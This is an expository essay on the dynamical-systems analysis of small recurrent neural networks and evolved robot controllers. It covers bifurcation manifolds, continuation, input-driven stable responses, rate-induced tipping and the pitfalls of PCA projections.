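A network of a hundred neurons has the same seven types of bifurcation as a network of four, and new types appear only at higher codimension. Langford analysed one of codimension 3, the cusp-Hopf bifurcation, in which a cusp and a Hopf bifurcation coincide. It needs only three neurons, and the behaviour near it includes bursts of oscillation and bistability between fixed points, limit cycles or tori (doughnut-shaped surfaces). In a network of n neurons, all n eigenvalues can be zero at once, which has a codimension of at least n, so the total number of types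 across all codimensions keeps growing with the network.

### Solving for the slopes first

Knowing the types does not tell anyone where they lie. Haschke and Steil (2004), in *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs*, found a way to calculate this for networks that update in discrete steps:

xₜ₊₁ = tanh(W xₜ + u)

Here x holds the neurons' outputs, W the weights and u the external inputs. The weights stay fixed, and the aim is to find which inputs cause a bifurcation. In discrete time, a fold occurs when an eigenvalue of the Jacobian reaches 1. A period-doubling bifurcation, in which the state starts to alternate between two values, occurs when an eigenvalue reaches −1. A Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the discrete counterpart of the Hopf bifurcation, occurs when a complex pair reaches magnitude 1.

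Finding bifurcations directly requires solving the fixed-point equation and the eigenvalue condition together, and the fixed-point equation has no general formula for its solution. Haschke and Steil avoided this problem by working with the slope of each neuron's S-curve at the fixed point, ψᵢ = 1 − xᵢ². The Jacobian depends on the state only through these slopes, so they solved the eigenvalue condition for the slopes first, then found the outputs and inputs that produce them. This last step is easy because the fixed-point equation can be rearranged to give u directly: u = artanh(x) − Wx.

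The surfaces branch when slopes are converted back to inputs. A slope of 0.36 could come from an output of 0.8 or −0.8, because an S-curve is equally steep at equal distances on either side of its midpoint. With two possible outputs for each of n neurons, one surface in the space of slopes becomes up to 2ⁿ branches in the space of inputs.

Beer's analysis of CTRNNs uses the same two stages. Consider two neurons with self-weights of 6 that inhibit each other with weights of −1. Setting the determinant of their Jacobian to zero gives the condition for a fold:

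ψ₁ = (1 − 6ψ₂)/(6 − 35ψ₂)

If ψ₂ is 0.16, then ψ₁ must be 0.1. A CTRNN neuron with output σ has slope σ(1 − σ), so the first neuron's output is 0.113 or 0.887 and the second's is 0.2 or 0.8. Each combination requires different biases:

| Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 | Bias θ₁ | Bias θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.113 | 0.2 | −2.54 | −2.47 |
| 0.113 | 0.8 | −1.94 | −3.30 |
| 0.887 | 0.2 | −3.06 | −1.70 |
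| 0.887 | 0.8 | −2.46 | −2.53 |

All four settings are folds with the same Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are 0 and −0.44. Varying ψ₂ turns each into a curve. Three neurons would give eight settings for each solution, ten would give 1,024, and twenty about a million.

Haschke and Steil concluded that computing and drawing the surfaces was "not feasible any more" for more than three neurons. The dimension of the surfaces increases the computation far more than the branching they blamed. To draw a surface, they sampled it on a grid in the space of slopes, which has n − 1 dimensions for n neurons. With a hundred values per dimension, the grid has 10,000 points for three neurons, or 80,000 after branching. For ten neurons, it has 10¹⁸ points, and branching multiplies that by another thousand.

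The space of slopes is simpler than the space of inputs, but cannot replace it. Haschke and Steil point out that a network with several coexisting fixed points can have the same slopes as one with a single stable fixed point. One would therefore see the bifurcation surfaces without knowing which behaviours they separate.

### How far the formulas go

Folds are easy to calculate one at a time in a network of any size. The determinant is linear in each slope, so when all the slopes but one are fixed, the last is given by a simple fraction. Hopf bifurcations are harder because they require two eigenvalues to add up to zero, and the network has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of eigenvalues. The resulting equation has degree n − 1 in each slope. Haschke and Steil accordingly found a quadratic for the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation in three neurons. With six neurons the degree reaches five, and equations of that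 degree have no general formula in ordinary roots, though a computer can still solve them numerically.

*Codimension-2 parameter space structure of continuous-time recurrent neural networks* (Beer, 2022), the journal version of the 2021 paper, derives conditions for all the codimension-2 bifurcations in the table. These conditions hold for any CTRNN, and Beer worked them out for circuits of one to four neurons, with closed formulas where possible and numerical solutions elsewhere.

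Some of these conditions break the separation between slopes and inputs. A cusp depends on how the S-curves bend as well as how steep they are. Because an S-curve bends upward below its midpoint and downward above it, two outputs with the same slope no longer satisfy the same equation. Each combination of upper and lower halves needs its own equation, but swapping upper and lower for every neuron at once leaves the equation unchanged, so n neurons need 2ⁿ⁻¹ equations, or 512 for ten neurons.

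Connections that run in only one direction can prevent some of this growth. In a network that Haschke and Steil call cascaded, groups of neurons pass signals forward and receive none back, so the bifurcation conditions split into separate conditions for each group. In their example, a two-neuron oscillator drives a third, bistable neuron. The inputs to the first two neurons switch the oscillation on and set its frequency, while the input to the third adjusts its amplitude. Haschke and Steil could work out the qualitative behaviour from the two parts without computing the full set of bifurcation surfaces. Beyond two neurons, Haschke's doctoral thesis, *Bifurcations in discrete-time neural networks*, examines only such cascades and selected slices of parameter space, because the number of branches grows exponentially.

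### Checking a point and mapping a boundary

Checking whether a known fixed point is about to bifurcate takes little computation, even in a large network. The computer builds the Jacobian and finds its eigenvalues, which show how close the point is to losing stability. This takes a few milliseconds for a hundred neurons and about a second for a thousand, since the time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons.

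Continuation software follows a bifurcation as parameters change. To trace a fold, it treats two parameters as unknowns along with the n neuron states. The n fixed-point equations and the condition that the Jacobian's determinant is zero give n + 1 equations in n + 2 unknowns, whose solutions form a curve. From a known point on the curve, the program takes a small step along the tangent, corrects the error and repeats. This also works for large networks because each step only requires solving linear equations.

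With three free parameters the solutions form a surface, so the program no longer has a single direction to follow. It has to cover the surface with patches, fit them together and detect when it returns to an area it has already covered. Guckenheimer, Krauskopf and colleagues (2015) reported in *Invariant Manifolds and Global Bifurcations* that continuation was a standard tool for curves, but that methods for higher dimensions were far less common. The fold surfaces of a hundred-neuron network have 10,099 dimensions when all weights and biases can vary.

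Biologists have the same problem with networks of genes that regulate one another. In *Global analysis of regulatory network dynamics*, Kepley, Mischaikow and Queirolo (2022) say that completely describing the dynamics over all parameters is infeasible except in the simplest cases. They predict roughly where the fold surface lies and then check, instead of mapping it. They base the prediction on a simplified model in which each gene switches abruptly at a threshold, so simple inequalities divide parameter space into regions.

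The simplest example from Kepley and colleagues has two genes that suppress each other, much like two mutually inhibiting neurons. Each gene's level can stay below its threshold, stay above it, or lie on either side depending on the other gene. This gives nine parameter regions, and the network is bistable only in the one where both genes' levels depend on each other in this way. Kepley and colleagues then return to the smooth equations, follow a path out of that region and look for a fold bifurcation along it.

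They used the method to find folds in a model with six variables and 54 parameters, and their statistical tests supported the coarse map as a rough guide to where several stable states coexist. Along some paths, however, a pair of fixed points appeared and then disappeared, forming a closed loop that continuation from another fixed point can miss.

A statistical description of parameter space can also replace a map. Some neurons have biases so extreme that the rest of the network can never move them off the flat ends of their S-curves. These saturated neurons have almost constant outputs, so they drop out of the dynamics. In *Saturation Probabilities of Continuous-Time Sigmoidal Networks*, Beer and Daniels (2010) calculated the probability that a random network of N neurons has M active ones. Their method needs 30 one-dimensional integrals to find the probability that all the neurons in a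 network of four are saturated, while an earlier method needed more than 250 million four-dimensional integrals.

For weights and biases drawn between −10 and 10, the probability that every neuron is active falls at first and then rises towards 1 as the network grows. Each neuron in a larger network can receive a wider range of total input, while the biases stay within the same limits. Saturation therefore simplifies many small random networks but hardly any large ones. When the range of biases was doubled, a four-neuron network was more likely than a two-neuron network to have exactly two active neurons. These probabilities take little computation to calculate, even with thousands of parameters, but they do not show which attractors a particular network has.

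### Incomplete lists of nearby portraits

Near a bifurcation, mathematicians usually change coordinates to leave as few terms as possible in the equations, then drop the smallest terms. The shortened equations have the same phase portraits as the full ones for the cusp, generalised Hopf and Bogdanov–Takens bifurcations, but near a zero-Hopf or Hopf–Hopf point the dropped terms can change the portrait.

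The shortened equations for a zero-Hopf point have a rotational symmetry that the full system generally lacks. This symmetry makes certain surfaces of trajectories coincide exactly. In the full system these surfaces separate, which can make the system chaotic. The gap between them shrinks exponentially near the bifurcation, faster than any power of the distance to it, so adding more terms to the shortened equations never reveals it.

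Baldomá, Ibáñez and Seara (2019), in *Hopf-Zero singularities truly unfold chaos*, proved that this chaos does occur near such points, under conditions that almost all systems of the relevant class satisfy and that researchers can check by calculation. Their theorem covers systems with analytic equations (those a power series can represent), which include CTRNNs. It does not describe everything that can happen nearby. *Unfolding a Bykov attractor* (2019) conjectured that chaotic attractors also arise there through the breakdown of a torus.

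### Bifurcations that leave every fixed point unchanged

All the bifurcations so far are local, so they can be detected from the eigenvalues of a fixed point. Global bifurcations rearrange trajectories elsewhere in state space and can leave every eigenvalue well away from zero. Guckenheimer and colleagues illustrate this with the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a two-variable model of a nerve cell. At the parameter values they use, the model has a stable fixed point, a saddle, a fixed point that repels in every direction, and a stable limit cycle around all three.

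When the parameter ε falls from 0.38 to 0.37, the three fixed points keep their types. At about 0.37515, however, a trajectory that leaves the saddle returns exactly to it, and this homoclinic bifurcation produces an unstable limit cycle. Before the bifurcation, states near the repelling point end up at the stable fixed point, and afterwards on the outer limit cycle. An eigenvalue check of the fixed points would not detect this bifurcation.

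Detecting such a change requires following the saddle's stable and unstable manifolds, the sets of states that approach the saddle forward and backward in time, respectively. In two dimensions, each consists of just two trajectories, which any simulation can trace. In a ten-neuron network, the stable manifold of a saddle with one unstable direction has nine dimensions. The consequences also become more complicated. With three variables, a trajectory can leave a saddle and spiral back into it, which produces chaos nearby if the saddle repels more strongly than it attracts.

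Software can follow some of these bifurcations once someone has found one. The continuation package AUTO, for example, can trace homoclinic trajectories. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) studies the manifolds themselves in trained piecewise-linear networks, the kind that SCYFI searches. In these networks, the manifolds form the boundaries between basins and can produce chaos where they intersect.

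### Do rare bifurcations matter to one network?

Someone explaining a single robot may reasonably doubt that any of this matters. With the weights fixed, one sensor moves the network's effective biases along a straight line. This line can cross a fold surface, as a line through a room can hit a wall, but it almost certainly misses every codimension-2 bifurcation, as it would miss the edges where the walls meet. Two sensors move the biases within a plane, which can contain isolated codimension-2 points, but the robot is very unlikely to pass exactly through one.

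This argument holds for networks with irregular weights, but symmetry can make otherwise rare bifurcations common. *Travelling waves and their bifurcations in the Lorenz-96 model* (2017) examines a simplified weather model with n identical variables in a ring and one adjustable parameter, the forcing. With 12 variables, waves with two crests and waves with three crests become unstable at exactly the same forcing, so varying that one parameter is enough to reach a Hopf–Hopf point. The same coincidence could occur in a controller made of identical, symmetrically connected parts.

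Beer has three reasons for studying codimension-2 bifurcations, none of which requires a network to sit exactly on one. First, these bifurcations affect the behavior of networks with nearby parameters. The neuron with a self-weight of 4.1, for instance, has such a narrow memory window because it lies so close to the cusp at 4. Second, they provide starting points for finding global bifurcations, several of which Beer traced outward from codimension-2 points in example circuits. Third, Beer wants a general theory of circuits, which has to include the rare cases. This last reason matters little to someone explaining one robot, though the first two can still be relevant.

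Haschke and Steil argue that even with fixed weights, a large network with only a few inputs has a complicated bifurcation diagram, because the bifurcation condition involves the states of all its neurons. In a constructed example, nine unconnected neurons have self-weights of 6 and biases of −3, and each sends a weak connection of a different, irregular strength to a tenth neuron that also has a self-weight of 6. Each of the nine can rest in a low, middle or high state, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. Each combination shifts the tenth neuron's two folds by a different amount, so varying that neuron's bias alone crosses 39,366 folds.

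Yet only 1,024 of these folds involve an attractor, and a robot would meet very few of them. If the other nine neurons have settled and stay where they are, the tenth jumps up at one fold as its bias rises and drops back at another as the bias falls. These two folds explain the behaviour, although the complete diagram is enormous even along a single line. Continuation from the robot's own resting state would find both folds without computing the rest of the diagram.

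The smaller diagram describes only the network it came from. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that 10,000 two-neuron networks, trained from random initial weights to reach a target state at a set time, solved this one task with qualitatively different dynamics. Three of the solutions lay on a plane through the four-dimensional weight space. Bifurcation lines divided this plane into regions with a stable state at the origin, regions with stable states elsewhere, and regions with limit cycles.

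## When the input keeps changing

A bifurcation diagram shows where a network settles at each value of an input, as if the input waited there. A robot's sensor readings change while its network is still responding to earlier ones, so the equation of the network becomes

dy/dt = F(y, I(t))

with an input I that depends on time. A phase portrait needs one direction of motion at every state. Here the direction depends on when the network reaches the state, so two trajectories can pass through the same point and go different ways. Mathematicians call such a system non-autonomous, and it has no single phase portrait. The same is true of recurrent language models, whose input changes with every word.

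### One portrait for each input value

The usual remedy is to hold the input constant at some value, draw the phase portrait, repeat this for other values and work out which bifurcations connect the portraits. Merritt and colleagues did this for the sensor of their three-neuron circuit. These portraits explain behaviour if the network's state stays close to an attractor of the portrait for the current input, follows that attractor as the input changes, and jumps only when a bifurcation removes that attractor.

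Analyzing the network as if its input were frozen works when the input changes slowly enough. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) explains that bifurcations of the frozen system account for sudden jumps in the limit of very slow change. How slowly the input must change depends on how quickly the network recovers from a disturbance. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) splits the gap between the state and the frozen fixed point into two parts at each time step. One is the previous gap multiplied by the Jacobian, which shrinks it. The other is the distance the fixed point moved because the input changed. The state stays close to the fixed point as long as the gap shrinks faster than the fixed point's movement widens it.

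In the bistable neuron from the first section (w = 6, θ = −3), the Jacobian at the low state is −0.61 when the input is zero, so a small displacement from equilibrium shrinks to about a third in 1.6 time constants. At an input of 0.4, just short of the fold at 0.415, the same recovery takes 7.6 time constants, and at the fold itself the linear recovery time is infinite. An input can therefore change slowly enough for the neuron to keep up in the middle of the range but too fast near the fold, where the diagram predicts a switch.

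### Crossing a fold takes time

As earlier sections showed, an input of 0.5 removes this neuron's low state. The neuron still slows down where that state used to be, and it takes about 15 time constants to pass y = 3, the separatrix that returns when the input ends. The delay follows from the neuron's speed, which is about 0.085 + 0.289x² at a distance x from the slowest point. A system that follows dx/dt = a + bx² takes a time of π/√(ab) to cross the whole slow region, or bottleneck, which is about 20 time constants here.

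A pulse of 0.5 that lasts ten time constants therefore fails to switch the neuron, even though it removes the low state during the pulse. When a robot's light sensor sweeps past a lamp, the duration of the flash can matter as much as its brightness, but a bifurcation diagram has no axis for duration.

A steadily rising input makes the neuron switch late. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (2024) illustrates this with the same kind of equation, but with a rising at a constant rate. The faster a rises, the further past the fold the jump occurs. Solving that equation for the bistable neuron shows that y passes 3 at an input of about 0.45 if the input rises by 0.001 per time constant, and at about 0.56 if it rises by 0.01. The diagram predicts the switch at 0.415 in both cases, which is roughly right for the slower rise, but with the faster rise the neuron switches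 at an input about a third higher than predicted.

### Losing an attractor that never disappears

Fast input changes can also switch a network without a bifurcation. This cannot happen in the single neuron for inputs between −0.415 and 0.415. Within that range, its low state always lies below y = 1.68 and its separatrix always lies above, so no change, however sudden, can carry the neuron across the separatrix.

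A second neuron removes this protection. Let it receive the same input I, respond with a time constant of 20, and inhibit the first neuron with a weight of −4:

dy₁/dt = −y₁ + 6σ(y₁ − 1) − 4σ(y₂) + I

20 dy₂/dt = −y₂ + I

With no input, the second neuron's output is 0.5, which lowers the effective bias of the first from −1 to −3. When the input is constant, the inhibition cancels nearly all of it. Even at I = 1, only 0.08 gets through, so the first neuron has a low and a high state at every constant input from 0 to 1, and no bifurcation occurs in that range. If the input rises from 0 to 1 over 200 time constants, the inhibition keeps pace, the uncancelled part stays below 0.16, and the first neuron remains low. If the input jumps from 0 to 1, the first neuron receives nearly all of it before the inhibition builds up, crosses its separatrix after about four time constants, and stays high.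 The neuron ends in different states even though the frozen-input portraits are the same in both cases.

In rate-induced tipping, the input changes fast enough to switch the system from one stable state to another. Frozen-input portraits can still warn of this if they include the basins. *Tipping mechanisms in a carbon cycle model* (2024) recommends checking which basin a stable state at one input value falls into at a later value. If that basin belongs to a different stable state, a fast enough change can cause tipping. For sudden steps, this can be checked without mapping the basins, by running one simulation for each attractor and each ordered pair of input values. Ten input values with three attractors each require 270 simulations, which is feasible for a network of any size.

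Gradual changes are harder to analyze because the result depends on the whole path of the input. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026) defines a rate as critical if both tracking and tipping occur at rates arbitrarily close to it. Where the boundary between the two outcomes involves a fractal saddle, the rates that lead to each can interleave at ever finer scales, so no single threshold separates safe rates from unsafe ones. Noise can also push a state across a separatrix while the input stays constant. *Position* (2026) distinguishes all these mechanisms and reports no known attempt to reproduce rate-induced tipping with a model that learns a system's dynamics from data.

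### Stable responses in place of attractors

Another approach is to study what the network does under one particular input sequence, rather than drawing phase portraits with the input held fixed. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) gives the necessary definitions for networks that update in discrete steps.

An entire solution is a sequence of states, extending infinitely into the past and future, that follows the network's rule under the given input at every step. It plays the role of a fixed point but moves over time. Starting the network from every possible state at some past time gives the set of states it could be in now. As the starting time moves further back, this set shrinks towards a limit, which is the pullback attractor at the present moment. The pullback attractor contains the current state of every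 entire solution.

A network has the echo state property for an input sequence if there is exactly one entire solution. The input history alone then determines the present state, regardless of the starting state. The name comes from reservoir computing, which leaves a network's random recurrent connections unchanged and trains only the output. Users of reservoir computing have long treated this property as a condition for reliable computation.

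Ceni and colleagues use an example from Kloeden to show that the property can be misleading. A single unit follows

xₖ₊₁ = tanh(uₖxₖ/(1 + |xₖ|))

where uₖ is 1/1.5 at all times before zero and 1.5 from then on. The only entire solution is x = 0, so the unit has the echo state property and zero is its pullback attractor. But from time zero onwards, every state other than zero moves away towards one of two other values. The pullback attractor describes where the distant past has brought the network, which need not be where it will go next. In *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025), the two kinds of attraction help to separate several notions of fading memory that researchers had used interchangeably, and counterexamples show that some of them do not imply others.

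For this reason, Ceni and colleagues count only entire solutions that attract all nearby states at a rate that does not depend on the starting time. The echo index is the number of these stable responses, provided they stay a minimum distance apart and together attract almost every starting state. If some states approach a chaotic set instead, the index is undefined.

In one example from Ceni and colleagues, the input to a two-neuron network jumps at random between two values. With the input held at either value, the phase portrait has two stable states and a saddle. They proved that the network has two stable responses under every such input sequence. Both responses keep changing, and the boundary between their basins moves too. Two starting states that differed by only 10⁻¹¹ followed this boundary together for about 230 steps, then went to different responses.

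### How the input changes the number of responses

If the input stays close to a constant value at which the network has several stable fixed points, each fixed point becomes a stable response that moves slightly with the input. Ceni and colleagues proved this for fixed points near which every step brings states closer to the fixed point. A weakly driven network therefore has at least as many stable responses as such fixed points, and typically exactly as many.

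Strong input usually leaves the network with a single response. It saturates the neurons, so their outputs hardly depend on their previous states and trajectories from all starting states converge. The proof of this convergence requires the input to reach every neuron directly, so it does not cover an agent such as the one Buckley and colleagues evolved, whose light sensor feeds only one neuron.

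Between these extremes, the strength of the input alone does not determine the number. A one-unit network, xₖ₊₁ = tanh(1.01xₖ + wuₖ), shows all three regimes. The inputs uₖ are random numbers between −1 and 1, scaled by w. Without input, the unit has two stable states, at about ±0.17. A constant input removes one of them if the input's size exceeds about 0.0007.

| Input scale w | Stable responses | Behaviour |
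|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 2 | The unit stays near whichever state it started closer to |
| 0.01 | 1 | It switches between the neighbourhoods of the two former states |
| 0.05 | 1 | It wanders around zero |

The speed at which the input changes also matters. Suppose the input to the bistable CTRNN neuron alternates between +1 and −1. The frozen-input portrait at +1 has only the high state, and the one at −1 has only the low state. If each input value lasts ten time constants, the neuron swings fully between the two states, and every starting state leads to the same response. If each value lasts only one time constant, the neuron doesn't have time to switch. It oscillates between about 0 and 0.9 if it starts low, and between about 5.1 and 6 if it starts high. The neuron then has two stable responses and can store a bit, even though each frozen-input portrait has only one attractor.

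Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, studied this effect for inputs that switch between a few fixed values. They used an exact form of the frozen-input method, recording which basin of the new portrait contains each attractor of the old one and following these links along the input sequence. They proved that if each value repeats often enough before the next switch, every distinct chain of attractors yields its own stable response. If one of the portraits has a single attractor that draws in all states, long enough repetitions leave only one response.

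With fewer repetitions, these links can miss responses. Ashwin and Ceni constructed two rules that each have exactly one attracting fixed point, but alternating them at every step produces infinitely many stable responses. They also examined a two-neuron network in which one input value gives two stable states and the other gives one. About 30 repetitions of the second value were enough to bring every state to the same side. With fewer, simulations from 50 starting states found one or two responses, depending on how many times each value was repeated. Runs of 100 steps were too short to separate real responses from trajectories that had not yet converged, but runs of 2,000 steps gave a clear boundary.

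A robot's controller can have different numbers of stable responses in two environments that produce the same range of sensor values, because one environment changes faster. A brief trial may also appear to show a lasting memory that would disappear in a longer trial.

Whether the count survives a small change of input depends on how the change is measured. Some common measures give almost no weight to the remote past and future. Ceni and colleagues proved that, under these measures, an arbitrarily small change can reduce any count to one, since it may include very strong input long ago and far ahead. If the change has to be small at every step, the result for weak forcing suggests that the count survives. Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems*, proved that the number of solutions is stable for generic inputs, without assuming that the network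 brings states closer together. A result for generic inputs allows exceptions, and the proof does not show whether the signals from a particular robot's sensors are among them. Ortega and Rossmannek also infer that any chaos in such a network comes from its input, but the random networks analysed by Stubenrauch and colleagues can be chaotic when the input is constant.

### Large networks with few responses

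A changing input does not always make a large network harder to describe. Ceni and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons to copy one of two fluctuating signals to its output. Brief pulses, about one every 100 steps on each of two control channels, indicated which signal to copy. Ceni and colleagues then switched off the pulses and started the network from 100 random states. Every trajectory joined one of two responses, one for each signal. Each response looked complicated because it followed the fluctuating inputs, but the network always returned to it from nearby states. To explain how the network remembers which signal to copy, we need these two responses and the pulses that move the network between them. The evidence is numerical, and 100 starting states could miss a response with a small basin of attraction.

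The input can also limit how many dimensions the activity occupies. *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (Fadera, 2025) measures this with the box-counting dimension, which describes how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. If a network has the echo state property, the dimension of its pullback attractor, taken over all the input sequences considered, is at most that of the set of sequences. If a smooth system with three variables generates the input, the states of such a network with a thousand neurons end up on a set of at most three dimensions.

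The bound is useful only if the inputs are limited. When the input can take any value in some range at every step, Fadera proved that, under further conditions on the network, the attractor has as many dimensions as there are neurons. In simulations with varied periodic inputs, the estimated dimension came close to the number of neurons, at 4.4 for five neurons, 9.1 for ten and 13.3 for fifteen. Other simulations used inputs from the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model whose attractor has a dimension of about 2.1. With these inputs, the upper bound failed for most networks whose weight matrix could stretch distances, possibly because they had lost the echo state property.

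The bound also depends on the input coming from an outside system, but when an evolved network controls a robot, the robot's movements partly determine what its sensors receive. The system that generates the input then includes the network itself, so one cannot work out the input's dimension first and use it to limit the network's.

### Two behaviours in one basin

This feedback through the world allowed some of Buckley and colleagues' agents to steer in two ways with a single attractor. Each agent was a disc of radius 1 with two motors. A light appeared 10 to 15 units away, and another replaced it after 40 to 60 units of time. Evolution went through four stages. In the first, agents had to approach lights with the sensor at the front. In the last, they had to cope with the sensor moving between front and back three times, without warning, within 16 lights. Agents were scored on their distance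 from each light over the last 25 time units, but the first light after a move did not count, which gave them time to adapt.

Buckley and colleagues carried out 50 four-neuron runs that favoured a single attractor, and two succeeded. In these runs, they set all the biases to zero, so that the state with zero activity was a fixed point, and rejected any mutation that made it unstable. This does not rule out other attractors, so they tested the two successful networks from 50 random states. Both always settled to the same fixed point. They also did so under constant input, across the whole range of sensor values the agents encountered.

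The frozen-input method clearly failed to explain the change in steering. Every frozen-input portrait of these controllers appeared to have one attractor, and no bifurcation in the portraits corresponded to the change. The difference was in the path the network's state took through the basin. In one test, Buckley and colleagues ran the same agent twice and moved the sensor in only one of the runs. The two neural trajectories were identical until the sensor first detected the light. After that, the agent with the moved sensor steered badly, its sensor readings weakened, and the unusual input carried the network's state to another part of the basin. By the next light the agent was steering in the new way, and the resulting sensor readings kept the network's state there.

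A network with two attractors can retain its way of steering indefinitely without input. A network with a single attractor needs the right input to arrive before its state decays, so a long enough period of darkness should erase its way of steering. Cutting off the input for a while, then restoring it and checking whether the behaviour resumes, should therefore distinguish the two mechanisms in a network of any size.

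Buckley and colleagues repeated the evolution with ten neurons and added a third group with zero biases but no stability requirement. Their percentages correspond to these numbers out of 50 runs:

| Ten-neuron networks | Successful runs | Used only one basin | Had only one attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Zero biases | 22 | 12 | 1 |
| Zero biases and stability requirement | 30 | 27 | 24 |

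Among the unconstrained networks, four of the seven that used only one basin had other attractors that the agents did not use. The same was true of 11 of 12 in the group with zero biases. In these cases, a complete list of attractors would have made the mechanism look more complicated than it was.

The success rates are weaker evidence. The difference between 14 and 30 successes is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 22 and 30 is not, so the benefit of the stability requirement itself is uncertain. In the four-neuron experiments, at least, the networks with this requirement also started with much smaller weights, which may have helped them. Buckley and colleagues called the comparison preliminary. It shows that larger controllers can solve this task without multiple attractors, but not that they rely less on them in general.

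### Making the system autonomous again

A changing input can always become part of a larger system whose rule stays the same. How much larger depends on the input.

If the input repeats with a fixed period, one can record the network's state once per period. The same rule takes each recorded state to the next, so the recorded states have an ordinary phase portrait, with one dimension per neuron, and ordinary bifurcations. *Attractor-merging Crises and Intermittency in Reservoir Computing* (2025) describes one such bifurcation in a recurrent network driven by a sine wave. The network has two mirror-image responses, which merge as its connections become stronger. It then switches irregularly between the two formerly separate patterns.

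If the input follows no such pattern, one can treat the entire input sequence as part of the state and shift it one place at each step. Ashwin and Ceni use this construction, as do Ortega and Rossmannek. The enlarged system is autonomous, so the standard theorems about attractors become available. However, its state now includes an infinitely long sequence, so the construction doesn't help with drawing phase portraits.

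A robot's body and surroundings produce its input, so the natural choice is to add them to the system being analysed, as Beer did for an object-catching agent. If the light stays still and the sensor is fixed to the body, a four-neuron light-seeking agent needs two more variables, its distance from the light and the light's direction relative to its heading. These determine the sensor reading, so the combined system has six variables and one phase portrait. When two of Merritt and colleagues' three-neuron agents meet on their ring, the system needs at least seven variables: six for the neurons and one for the distance between the agents. A real robot also has joints, momentum and several objects around it, which all add variables.

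In the combined system, the position of the light sensor is a parameter. Moving the sensor from front to back changes the phase portrait of the network, body and light together, but not any portrait of the isolated network. The two ways of steering may therefore belong to attractors of two different combined systems, but Buckley and colleagues did not test this. It is also uncertain whether attractors are the right thing to look for in the combined system. A new light appeared every 40 to 60 time units, and some neurons could have time constants as long as 148, so an agent could complete the task before the combined system had settled.

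## What is lost when a high-dimensional system is drawn in two or three dimensions

Even a four-neuron light-seeking agent has six variables once its body and surroundings are counted as part of the system, which is too many to draw directly. Researchers usually plot a projection, showing a few of the variables, or mixtures of them, and leaving out the rest.

### What a flat portrait guarantees

If a system has only two variables and its rule does not change with time, trajectories in its phase portrait never cross, because each state has exactly one velocity and therefore one future. States inside a closed trajectory, such as a limit cycle, stay inside because they could leave only by crossing it. Two-variable systems that change continuously also cannot be chaotic. Because a trajectory cannot cross its own path, one that stays within a bounded area and away from fixed points must approach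 a closed loop, as the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem proves.

A projection guarantees none of this. Suppose a network has three of the bistable neurons from earlier sections (w = 6, θ = −3), neuron 3 inhibits neuron 1 with a weight of −1, and we draw only neurons 1 and 2. At y₁ = 3.5, if neuron 3 is in its low state, neuron 1 rises at a speed of 0.16 and settles in its high state. If neuron 3 is in its high state, neuron 1 falls at a speed of 0.70 and settles in its low state. Two trajectories can therefore pass through the same point of the drawing in different directions, just as they can under a changing input.

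When a high-dimensional system is drawn on a page, a single point can represent states in two different basins, so no curve on the page can separate them. In a ten-neuron network, the nine-dimensional boundary between two basins usually projects onto a whole area of the page. A closed loop also no longer confines the states inside it. With a third variable, a state can leave by passing over or under the loop, though in the drawing it seems to cross it.

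A system that is not chaotic can produce a tangled drawing. If two independent, perfectly regular rhythms have frequencies in the ratio 1 to √2, plotting one against the other produces a curve that crosses itself endlessly and fills a rectangle.

Plotting three variables instead of two mostly hides the effects of the variables left out. Curves that run in different directions soon cross in two dimensions but nearly always miss each other in three. A three-dimensional plot of a hundred-neuron network can therefore look orderly even when the three plotted variables do not determine what happens next. Comparing the velocities of plotted points that lie close together is a better check. If neighbouring points often move in different directions, variables outside the plot are affecting their motion.

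Some information survives projection. A fixed point stays a point, and a closed loop stays closed. The usual perpendicular projection never increases distances, so two attractors that are far apart in the drawing must be different. But attractors that coincide in the drawing may be far apart in the network. If two states of a hundred-neuron network differ in a random direction, a two-dimensional projection keeps on average 2% of the squared distance between them, so they look about one-seventh as far apart as they are.

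### A circle that hides a switch

The usual way to choose the axes is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first two or three become the axes. PCA works well when the largest movements are also the ones that matter, but this is not guaranteed.

Suppose 99 neurons of a walking robot follow a rhythmic input from outside the network and drive its legs. The state of each of these neurons swings 3 above and below its average, with the peaks spread evenly over the cycle. The hundredth neuron is the bistable neuron, which is unconnected to the rest and steers the robot left while its state is at 0.42 and right while it is at 5.58. Half the recordings show left turns and half show right turns.

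Each leg neuron has a variance of 4.5, which gives a total of 445.5, divided equally between the first two components. The switch has a variance of 6.66, all of it in the third component. A drawing of the first two components accounts for 98.5% of the variance and shows a single circle, which is the same for left and right turns. The omission is easier to overlook in larger networks, because the switch's share of the variance shrinks:

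| Neurons | First two components | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.9% | 14.1% |
| 100 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.85% | 0.15% |

The drawing leaves out a direction in which a small push can change the robot's behavior. If the leg neurons have time constants of one and no connections among themselves, a push of 20 along either axis of the drawing, almost the radius of the circle, fades to less than 1% of its size within five time constants and doesn't affect the steering. A push of only 2.6 on the switch carries it past its separatrix at 3.00, and the robot turns the other way from then on. PCA can omit the switch because it ranks directions by how far the state travels along them, which need not match how much they affect the outcome.

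A third axis would be enough to show the switch here. But if the leg neurons followed 33 unrelated rhythms, with three neurons to each, the switch would be the last of 67 components.

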